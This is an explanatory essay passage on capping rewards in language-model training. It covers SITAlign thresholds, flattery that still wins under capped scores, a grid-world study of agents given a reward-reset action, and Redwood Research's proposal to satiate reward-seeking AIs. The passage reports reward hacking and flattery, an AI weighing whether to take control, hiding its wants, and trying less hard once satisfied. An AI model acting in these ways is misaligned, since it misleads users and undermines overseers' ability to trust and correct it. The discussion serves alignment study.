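Limiting the average reward also does little to limit the scores of single answers. A policy whose answers score 2 half the time and 10 the other half has the same average as one whose answers all score 6. Dai and colleagues object that the method keeps the policy close to the starting model regardless of where the reward model is reliable, so it may block good answers that the reward model could have judged correctly.

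When developers have several goals, they may want to cap some and maximise others. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* draws on Simon's idea in this way. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which steers a model as it writes, token by token, without retraining it:

maximise average r₁ − β × KL, subject to average rᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every other goal i

Each of the other goals has a weight that drops to zero when the answer is on course to clear the threshold comfortably. The aim is only to pass on those goals, but to do better than a pass on the first.

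To set the threshold for harmlessness, the researchers ran a small experiment in which they sorted a model's answers by a harmlessness score from −36 to 0 and had GPT-4 judge them. More than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher were harmless, so they proposed −12. They report that, on safety-related prompts, SITAlign then beat the leading method for combining goals by 22.3% in GPT-4's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness while meeting the harmlessness threshold.

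A threshold that allows up to one in ten answers to be harmful seems low for a safety limit. The share of harmless answers kept rising with the score, so the data didn't show where more harmlessness stops mattering. SITAlign also maximises the helpfulness score without a cap, so it doesn't protect against errors in that score.

The log-sigmoid formula can also combine goals, by adding the capped rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the capped rewards favour the first answer, because adding logarithms multiplies the chances, giving 81% for the first and about 45% for the second. A very high score on one goal can no longer make up for a failure on the other. These products are the chances of being good on both goals only if raters judge the two independently.

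### When the score itself is wrong

Suppose raters like flattery, and the reward model scores an honest answer 2 points above the reference answer and a false, flattering answer 6 points above it. Preference As Reward shrinks the gap between them from 4 points to 0.12, but the flattering answer still scores higher, as it would under any formula that keeps the scores in the same order. A cap therefore slows training towards the wrong answer but doesn't reverse it.

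The overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured don't cover errors in the labels themselves. A cap can help when a reward model stops agreeing with its labels, especially if the cap is set at the reward level where that happens. But if the labels are wrong, the gold score is wrong too, and using it to choose the proxy reward at which to cap would put the cap in the wrong place.

A high score is also only a rough sign that a reward model is judging an answer unlike its training data. An excellent answer in a familiar style may deserve its high score, and a strange answer may get a middling score it doesn't deserve. Dai and colleagues' training method targets unfamiliarity directly. It gives the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data doesn't support, and leaves the estimates for all other tokens unchanged. In their experiments, this prevented overoptimisation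 better than the methods they compared it with. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists further alternatives, including watching for warning signs and stopping early.

### A capped reward that agents still exploited

An agent can't gain more than the maximum by exploiting a capped reward, so we might expect it to collect that maximum and then get on with the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with agents in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps.

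Besides the reward for finishing, the agent got a reward for relieving three needs: exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows at every step, and the matching event lowers it. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At every step, the agent earns the fall in D, or loses the rise. Over a whole attempt, the steps in between cancel:

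(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + ... + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ ≤ 0.75

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Agents learned the first task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 with it. They learned the other task in 20 of 20 runs without it and in none of 20 with it.

The agents that failed would have earned more reward by solving the task. The best strategies Metoyer found used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal, for a total return of at least 1.46. The failed agents ended up with about 0.7, close to the most they could get without finishing. Their behaviour stayed nearly random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than chance. Metoyer therefore concludes only that they failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper with the reward. He suggests, but didn't test, that nearly random behaviour already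 collects most of the capped reward, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little effect on what the agents learn.

In one comparison on the first task, the capped reward helped when agents couldn't reset it, with 20 of 20 runs succeeding, against 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. It did harm when agents could reset it, and only 1 of 20 runs succeeded. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised this to only 3 of 20, but a penalty of 0.1 restored all 20. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep resetting with the larger penalty. In all, 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, and he reports each failure.

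The study covers two simple tasks and one learning method, and Metoyer calls any link to language models speculation. A chatbot can't normally reset its own reward, but it may have an easy trick that works nearly as well. If flattery earns 0.998 out of 1 under Preference As Reward, being right as well can add at most 0.002. With a cap, training would then barely favour a flattering true answer over a flattering false one. Metoyer's results suggest making the trick less rewarding, for example with a separate penalty for flattery, although that requires a way to detect it.

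### Giving a model the score it seeks

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) applies the idea of "good enough" to a model's motives during use. Training on imperfect rewards might produce an AI that seeks high scores for their own sake. If developers give those scores only for work that looks good, such an AI has a reason to cheat. The post proposes giving it nearly the full score on every task unless the developers catch it undermining their control, plus an optional small bonus for good work. To limit the resources this takes, they could compute a training update with the promised reward but never use the updated model.

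To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, plus any bonus, and a 99% chance of getting whichever of its easily satisfied wants matters most to it. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. In theory, an AI whose wants are all easy to satisfy should then try to take control only if it thinks its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times the chance that the developers will keep their promise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that they will, its chance of success would have to be above about 79%.

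Redwood Research compares an AI that wants reward to a hungry dog. Hunger keeps a dog obedient while its trainer is watching and controls the food, but works less well when the dog is out of sight or finds food elsewhere. When nobody can check an AI's work, as with much AI safety research, the AI is like the dog out of sight. An AI that already has its reward may be freer to do this work as its developers intended, provided its other motives are good.

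That condition also creates one of the drawbacks Redwood Research concedes. If an AI is 90% motivated by easily satisfied wants and 10% by a desire for power, satisfying the former could leave the desire for power driving its behaviour. The AI may also distrust the offer or hide what it wants. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences, though it chose a donation to charity. Redwood Research doesn't expect the approach to work indefinitely, because an AI far more powerful than its developers might take control anyway.

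A satisfied model might also try less hard, for instance by giving up after its code has failed the tests ten times, when the prospect of a higher score would have kept it going. Some commenters on a draft thought this was almost certain, while others couldn't see why it would happen. Redwood Research suggests training the model to work as hard as before, but warns that this training could make the model harder to satisfy. Developers could measure the loss of effort before using the method widely, but only on tasks whose results they can check, and the proposal matters most for tasks where they can't.
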